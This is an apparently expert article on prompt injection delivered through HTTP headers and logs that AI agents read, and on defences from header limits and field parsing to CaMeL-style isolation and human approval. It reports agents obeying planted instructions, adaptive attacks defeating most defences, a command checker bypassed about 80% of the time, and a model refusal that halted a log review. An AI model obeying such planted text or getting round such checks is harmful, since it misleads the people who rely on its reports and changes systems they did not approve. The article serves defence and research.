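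A developer who writes "follow the setup instructions on this site" almost certainly means the instructions on the page, and doesn't know that the server can send others in headers the developer doesn't see. Although the agent did, in one sense, what it was told, a careful human assistant who found an odd command in the headers would ask before running it. The refusals in ordinary tasks are reassuring, but they don't show that Claude Code would resist a more convincing header, because it did obey Tenet's better-disguised payload.

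Khodayari and colleagues ran a larger test with a narrower task, asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections they had collected, each in four formats. Only the raw-response format included the headers. The models followed the planted instruction in 0.2% of raw-response runs (two or three out of 1,300), compared with 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text.

The researchers warn that the low figure does not prove resistance, because a quarter of the raw responses produced errors, often by being too long for the model. Excluding the failed runs raises the rate only to about 0.3%, so the errors cannot explain most of the difference. The sample itself is a better reason for caution, because the 100 injections came from all parts of the web page as well as from headers, and most were crude commands of a kind that models have learned to resist.

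Signals Corps rates the current threat from injections in response headers as low. This assessment is more credible because the company would benefit from rating the threat as high.

### Different headers for different visitors

Andrews is more concerned about servers that show agents different content from what people see. In the scan, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, as one. Nothing suggests that these sites were attacking anyone, but a server that can recognise an agent can also send planted text only to agents. An engineer who later opened the same address in a browser would find nothing wrong, even in the headers.

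CCBot is easy to recognise because its User-Agent string contains its name. An agent that hides its identity may still be identifiable from its other request headers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested agents including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that the order of their headers varied widely, whereas a browser under human control sends them in a fixed order. The agent Browser Use also sent combinations of header values that no real browser would produce.

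For the same reason, the scans could have missed attacks. A malicious server might send its planted header only to Claude Code and give CCBot an ordinary page. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, as Google notes about its own search of the crawl. The count of 30 sites covers only what a well-known crawler received on public pages, so more sites may try to manipulate a real agent.

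### Have attackers used request headers outside the laboratory?

None of this shows whether criminals are sending planted text in the other direction, to companies whose models read logs. The only public evidence for that comes from demonstrations. Researchers sent the payloads in the attacks on Gemini Cloud Assist, OpenClaw and Cloudflare, and LevelBlue calls its own examples "proof of concepts only". No published honeypot study, server log analysis or incident report appears to document an attacker using a User-Agent string to instruct a defender's model.

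A few findings resemble headers addressed to AI agents. For example, the security company Sysdig recorded real attacks in June 2026 whose User-Agent strings named the flaw being targeted. Sysdig attributes the odd wording to the attackers' own language model, not to an attempt to influence someone else's model.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used planted text for defence. Their honeypot, a fake server meant to attract attackers, contained instructions that only an AI agent would be likely to follow, so any visitor that followed them revealed itself. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents. They searched for models among the attackers, and their results don't show how many attackers were trying to manipulate a model on the defenders' side.

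Evidence of malicious instructions is firmer for web pages than for request headers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl's pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, but that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. These attackers could easily try request headers next, but the increase in malicious web pages isn't evidence that they have.

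Tenet's Agentjacking tests reached agents at real organisations, but the researchers sent the payloads themselves and used false error reports instead of headers.

### Why a crawl cannot settle the question

Searching 217 million responses reveals nothing about attacks through request headers, because a crawler records only its own exchanges with servers. CCBot sends a server a request with its own User-Agent string and saves the reply. If an attacker sends the same server a poisoned request, that request goes into the server's log, and perhaps the log of a firewall in front of it. The server does not pass it on to CCBot, so searching all 2.17 billion pages would not find it either.

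The logs that would help are private, but a company that runs many websites, or a firewall provider such as Cloudflare, could search its own for User-Agent strings that address a language model. This search should produce fewer false matches than a search of web pages. Google got many false matches from research papers and other pages that only discuss prompt injection, and people seldom discuss anything in a User-Agent string.

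But a search for familiar phrases would mostly find crude attacks and miss false diagnoses like those that deceived the operations agents. Some matches would also come from researchers and security scanners testing for the flaw, whose requests can look just like an attacker's.

Honeypots would be good at detecting an attacker who sends the same header to thousands of servers, as attackers did with Log4Shell, but an attacker targeting one company would have no reason to send anything to a honeypot. A poisoned header in any log is evidence only of an attempt. To find out whether it worked, an investigator would also need the agent's records to see whether the model read the entry and what it did next.

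## Where to inspect, sanitise or contain metadata fields

A company can rarely tell from a log entry whether a planted instruction worked, but it can control what happens to the text before and after a model reads it. Suppose an attacker sends this request to a company's website, and an agent later looks into a rise in 404 errors:

```
GET /old-login.php HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/141.0.0.0 Safari/537.36 [PLANTED TEXT]
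```

The planted text can pass through six stages before it does any harm. The table gives a typical control for each.

| Stage | Control | Removes | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Size limit | Very long headers | Short payloads | Some genuine requests fail |
| Log writing | Escaping special characters | Forged entries | Ordinary sentences | Almost nothing |
| Retrieval | Dropping or parsing fields | All free text in those fields | Text in fields nobody listed | Details that some tasks need |
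| Model input | Marking untrusted text | Many crude instructions | Plausible false claims | A longer prompt |
| Output | Checks by ordinary code | Links, known secrets, some false details | Omissions and bad judgements | Less flexible answers |
| Action | Fewer permissions, approval | Changes the agent may not make | False reports | Slower repairs |

### Size limits and firewall blocks

The size limit on a header depends on the software that receives it. Apache accepts 8,190 bytes in one header field by default, according to Tenable's *10.3 Ensure the LimitRequestFieldsize Directive is Set to 1024 or Less*. The web server nginx accepts 8 KB in a single field by default and answers a longer one with error 400, according to its *Module ngx_http_core_module*. Zuplo, which sells software for managing web APIs, lists 16 KB for recent versions of Node.js and 8 to 48 KB for Tomcat.

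Cloudflare used to allow 16 KB for one header and 32 KB for all headers together. Cloudflare's *Increased HTTP header size limit to 128 KB* (2025) announced that the total limit is now 128 KB and that a single header can use all of it. At about six characters a word, Apache's default limit allows more than 1,300 words, and Cloudflare's allows more than 20,000.

The Center for Internet Security advises Apache users to lower the limit to 1,024 bytes, but an attacker could still add about 150 words to an ordinary browser's User-Agent. The limit also applies to every other header, including some that need to be long. Tenable's *The HTTP request header field size must be limited* puts genuine authentication headers at up to 12,392 bytes, which is too long even for Apache's default. A limit low enough to hinder an attacker would therefore break some people's logins. OpenClaw's patch avoids this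 by shortening only the logged copy, although the 300 characters it keeps are still enough for a short false diagnosis.

A stricter HTTP standard would not help much. Mark Nottingham, one of the standard's editors, points out that servers and firewalls impose their own limits regardless of the specification, and that publishing a maximum would be "an inducement for attackers".

GhostJacking showed that a web application firewall that blocks the example request still copies the planted text into its log. The log has to include that text so analysts can see which rule the request broke.

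A new firewall rule against User-Agent strings that contain instructions would also write the payloads it recognised to a log that security agents are especially likely to read. Any cleaning therefore has to cover the firewall's log as well as the server's.

### Encoding the text in the log

Escaping special characters is worth doing because it stops forged entries, but it leaves the planted sentence readable. Encoding more of the text makes it harder for a person to read but does not reliably stop a model. In Pasquini and colleagues' booking application, badly garbled payloads still worked four times out of five.

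wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes a real log entry from June 2026 that had a different effect. A visitor had added an extra parameter to one of the site's web addresses, and it contained a stock prompt injection phrase. The page ignored the parameter, but the server logged the address with its spaces and quotation marks in percent codes. An agent later searched the log, came across the phrase and stopped with a policy refusal.

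The phrase interrupted the log review even though nobody had attacked anything and the agent did nothing harmful. An attacker could presumably do this on purpose, to stop a SOC's agent from reading the entries that record an intrusion. A model that refuses to continue when it detects an injection is safer than one that obeys it, but the log review is left unfinished either way.

### Dropping fields and parsing the User-Agent

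Filtering works best when software fetches log entries for the model, because the company knows the task by then. An agent that counts failed requests per hour needs only the time and status code, so the search tool can leave out the User-Agent, the Referer and other client-supplied text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a booking assistant. The assistant looks up free times in a calendar without seeing event descriptions, where somebody might have planted text.

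Dropping a field removes every payload in it, however well the attacker wrote it, but finding all the fields is difficult. If the tool drops the User-Agent but keeps the requested path, the attacker can move the payload there. Statistics can also reintroduce dropped text. A list of the ten most common User-Agent strings still contains the strings, and an attacker can get a payload onto the list by sending enough requests.

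Some tasks do need to know the browser. A program can read the User-Agent string and pass on only a browser, a major version and an operating system:

```
Received:   Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; …) … Chrome/141.0.0.0
            Safari/537.36 [PLANTED TEXT]

Passed on:  browser: Chrome
            version: 141
            system: macOS
            unrecognised text: yes
```

The parser must take the browser and system names from fixed lists and accept only a number as the version. Any name not on its list should become "other". If the parser copied unfamiliar product names into the browser field, an attacker could write the payload as a series of product names, which HTTP's grammar allows.

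This loses very little information for Chrome. According to http.dev, a reference site for web developers, Chrome now replaces its minor version numbers with zeros and reports every Android phone as model "K" running Android 10. It loses more for search crawlers, whose User-Agent strings often include a link to their documentation, and for unusual devices that aren't on the list.

Browsers can also send this information in separate fields. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a specification from a web standards community group, proposes them to avoid the "historical baggage" of the User-Agent header. Separate fields are easier to check, but the client still fills them in, so a log reader would need the same fixed lists.

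### One copy for investigators and another for the model

Investigators often need the original text that the parser discards. If an attacker tried to exploit Log4Shell through the User-Agent, the parsed version would record only that the text was unrecognised, not which flaw the attacker was targeting. After a prompt injection, the original wording lets an investigator search other logs for the same payload and work out why the AI agent behaved as it did.

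A company can meet both needs by storing the original bytes unchanged and giving the model a derived view, meaning a cleaned copy that software makes for the purpose. For the example request, it might look like this:

```
VALUE                             WHERE IT COMES FROM
time: 14 Oct 2026, 09:21:07       server
address: 203.0.113.7              network connection
status: 404                       server
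path: no matching page            check against the site's pages
browser: Chrome 141, macOS        client's claim
unrecognised text: yes            parser
original: record 48213            raw log, investigators only
```

The right-hand column is the provenance. Ordinary code has to add it when it fetches the entry, because an attacker can write a false label into the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it, and ignoring any origin stated in the text, fixed this. The paper also recommends storing a hash of each piece of text, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the original.

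Labels can get lost when the agent writes notes for later. The same paper cites tests of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48 of them, merging old notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust its source. A claim from a User-Agent string could then reappear later as one of the agent's own findings. Storing a label with every note eliminated the unauthorised actions that had resulted from losing those limits.

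The derived view protects the model only if the agent cannot open the original. A clean search tool would do little for OpenClaw if its agent could still read the raw log file from the command line. An analyst who copies the original entry into a chatbot also removes that protection. For the same reason, wal.sh's suggestion to use a script that decodes a suspicious parameter and prints it as a plain string seems too weak. This keeps the computer from running the text, but the model still reads it.

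### Detecting rare attacks

If a company hides the User-Agent only when a detector flags it as malicious, most of the headers it hides may be harmless, because malicious ones are rare. For example, suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of which carry a payload. If its detector catches 90% of payloads and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, it will flag about 9 malicious requests and 100,000 harmless ones each day.

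| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a payload | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each alarm would need almost 280 hours to review one day's alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 1.1 million.

Parsing first would help. If 99% of harmless User-Agent strings matched a known browser exactly (another illustrative figure), the detector would have to examine only about 100,000 requests. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine real ones, which is a lot to review.

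Nobody would have to review the alarms if software hid the User-Agent in every flagged entry, and most tasks would not suffer from 100,000 missing headers. But a company that can do without those headers can probably do without the whole field, and removing it would also remove the tenth payload, which the detector misses. A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for payloads that resemble normal operations text, since the guardrails in LogJack caught almost none of them.

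### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

If some of the client's text has to reach the model, the developer can mark it as untrusted. Tags around the text are the simplest way, as in Pandey and Bhujang's structured mode. Data-marking goes further and puts a special character between all the words:

```
Chrome/141.0.0.0^Safari/537.36^[PLANTED^TEXT]
```

The prompt then includes an instruction to treat text with this mark as data and not to follow instructions in it. Imitating a closing tag is less useful to an attacker when the mark runs through the entire text, especially if the software picks a new character each time. The model still processes the sentence, though, and may treat it as true.

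Developers also train models to rank instructions, with the system prompt first, the user's request second and tool results last. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction. A wal.sh summary of OpenAI's 2024 work on this method calls it a "probabilistic defense" without a formal guarantee.

Ranking helps when a log entry gives an order, but much less against a false diagnosis like those that fooled the operations agents.

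### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many defences look good only because their developers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt with delimiters, and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but more than 95% succeeded when a program kept rewriting the attacks and building on the best ones.

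In one successful attack, the planted text looked like an access check that the agent had to complete before continuing the user's task. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the agent treated the check as part of carrying it out.

Other researchers found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

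Current frontier models are much harder to fool, although a determined attacker still succeeds fairly often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini and several open-weight models in 100 scenarios. In each scenario, a model used tools for an ordinary task, and the last tool result contained the attacker's text. Teams of AI agents wrote the attacks, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best attempts. An attack counted as a success only if the target called a specific unrelated tool with almost exactly the right inputs.

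The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios when attackers had 150 queries, and in 66% when they had the full budget. The open-weight models, including Kimi K3, did much worse. More capable attackers had more success against every model, so a defence that holds today may weaken as attackers get better models.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a poisoned header. The researchers turned off Gemini's external protections and chose harmless actions as the attackers' goals, which a model would probably refuse less often than a change to DNS. An outsider who plants instructions in a company's log also doesn't usually see the agent's response. But they can test the attack on the same public model first, and a program can easily send 150 queries.

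Anthropic's results look better. Simon Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his running commentary, that Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack its coding agent in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. All 720 attempts failed against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a separate check approves or blocks the agent's actions. If each scenario counts only once, the attacks' true success rate could still be around 4%.

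Willison also describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secrets. He thinks the progress is real but wants more independent confirmation, and he still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Keeping log text away from decisions

Another approach assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designing agents so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

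One containment design suits logs quite well. A separate model call reads each entry and can answer only a fixed question, such as whether the request looks like an attack. Ordinary code then counts the answers. A poisoned entry can corrupt its own answer but not the answers for other entries. However, because no model sees the entries together, this design may miss an attack that spreads a few failed logins across many accounts.

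CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. It uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees the logs. A quarantined model reads the logs but has no tools. Suppose the user asks for a summary of yesterday's failed requests and a ticket for the operations team. The privileged model might write:

```
entries = search_logs(day="yesterday", status=404)
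summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these entries", entries)
create_ticket(title="Failed requests", text=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If the example request is among the entries, its payload reaches only the quarantined model. That model may write a false summary, but it cannot add a fourth line that changes a DNS record.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter also tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A policy written in code checks these tags before each tool call. For example, a policy could let anyone open a ticket but forbid blocking an address that came from untrusted text, since an attacker might supply an important customer's address.

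Such policies check one call at a time, so they can miss a dangerous sequence of calls. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent and ran them through a simplified version of CaMeL. It stopped the plan that blocked a suspect address but allowed plans that isolated a computer without approval or never isolated it. Their extension, which checks the whole program before it runs, caught all seven. This was expected, because the researchers had written each plan to break one of their rules, but the test does show that tags alone miss some unsafe plans.

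The separation also makes the system somewhat less useful. With a small Claude model, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks that involved no attack. CaMeL and the extension both blocked 17 plans. A better model would probably finish more tasks, but some of the blocked plans would need looser policies.

These designs are harder to apply to troubleshooting. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that they work poorly when the necessary steps depend on the untrusted data. An operations agent has this problem because it cannot plan a repair before reading the logs. The privileged model could instead offer a short list, such as restarting the service, undoing the last update or calling an engineer, and let the quarantined model choose. A diagnosis planted in the logs could still cause the wrong choice, but it could not add the attacker's software repository to the list.

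Several agents working together create another gap. If one agent copies an attacker's phrase from a log into its instructions for a second agent, the second agent's privileged model will read the phrase as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) prevents this by passing untrusted values separately from the instructions, with their tags attached.

### Checking the answer

Ordinary code can also check what the model writes before anyone reads it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an AI attacker against nine defences meant to protect secrets in a model's prompt. Across more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Code that checked each response before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

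That code presumably had a definite list of secrets to look for. There is no such list for a log summary, but some of the summary's details are still easy to check. A program could compare every address in the summary with the addresses in the log, which would have caught the false ones in LevelBlue's examples unless the attacker had chosen an address from another entry. It could also count the blocked requests and show the total next to the summary, so that an analyst would notice if the model wrongly reported little suspicious activity.

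Removing links, as Google did in Gemini Cloud Assist, is another check of this kind. None of these checks can detect when an attack is wrongly described as "routine traffic", because that requires judging the evidence rather than looking up a detail.

### Read-only access, command checks and human approval

The last stage is to limit what the agent can change. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that reviews blocked requests needs to read the firewall log but doesn't need to edit DNS records. If the agent has read-only access, a payload can still distort its report but can't cause changes that an engineer would have to undo.

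Read-only access is harder to arrange than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite find, a command that searches for files but can also run a program on each one it finds. They recommend a purpose-built search tool instead. An agent that can fetch web pages can leak information by putting it in the address it requests, without changing anything on the company's systems.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* places read-only assistants at the lowest level of autonomy. At higher levels, an agent may propose changes but not apply them, and an agent that can apply them must pass checks it cannot bypass. The survey finds fairly strong evidence that read-only assistants are useful, but much less complete evidence about agents that change configurations, which is another reason to start with read-only assistants.

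If the agent needs to make changes, software can check each command first. Willison reports that Anthropic compared its automatic check with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check would have blocked 89% of the commands.

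Paid testers have less to lose than engineers looking after their own company's servers, so the 13.6% figure may be too pessimistic. But people who approve harmless commands all day stop reading them. The automatic check has weaknesses too. The security researcher Johann Rehberger says he got malicious code past it about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked Claude's attempt.

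A general check also has trouble with commands that are dangerous only in context. For example, changing a DNS record is routine if the new address belongs to the company, but a serious attack otherwise. A rule that allows only the company's own addresses would handle this better than a model-based check of the command.

Human approval fails in a different way if the reviewer sees only the agent's account. In GhostJacking, the agent could have asked for permission to resolve a scanner's finding, and a careful engineer might well have agreed. A more useful request would look like this:

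```
Agent's reason:     Resolve a scanner finding about DNS
Exact change:       www.example.com, address record
                    198.51.100.5 → 203.0.113.80
Outside text read:  User-Agent of a blocked request
```

The model writes only the first item. Ordinary code copies the second from the tool call and the third from the provenance labels, because a misled model may also misreport what it read. The code cannot identify which sentence misled the model, but it can list the untrusted text in the prompt and link to the originals. The engineer can then look for the finding in the scanner's records. The approval should cover only that change and expire after one use, so the agent cannot apply it to a different record later.

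This takes a minute or two, which is practical for a few DNS changes a month but not for every command in a debugging session. Companies that want people to read the requests therefore have to send them fewer requests.

### Filter the fields or limit the actions?

The best argument for filtering is that it protects the agent's conclusions. An analyst who relies on a false summary may ignore a break-in, and tighter permissions don't prevent that. Dropping or parsing a field also works equally well whatever the model or the wording of the injection, whereas a detector or a warning in the prompt has to be retested when either the model or the wording changes. The User-Agent is especially easy to give up because most investigations need at most the browser name and version.

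But filtering depends on a complete and current list of fields, and it misses any text that doesn't pass through the filter. Agents also read support tickets, error reports and web pages, many of them for their free text.

Limits on an agent's actions still apply when the payload goes undetected, whether it arrived in a header or a ticket. They also contain mistakes that involve no attacker, such as the dangerous commands that Llama issued on LogJack's harmless controls. However, they have a bigger drawback, because a company that buys an agent to repair its systems gets less from one that can only make suggestions.

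Restricting permissions therefore seems the better place to start for an agent that can change live systems, since one missed field could otherwise cause serious damage. A SOC assistant that only writes summaries has few permissions to remove, so filtering metadata and checking the assistant's answers matter more. The two approaches can be combined, and doing both would take fairly little effort for the Cloudflare customers exposed to GhostJacking.
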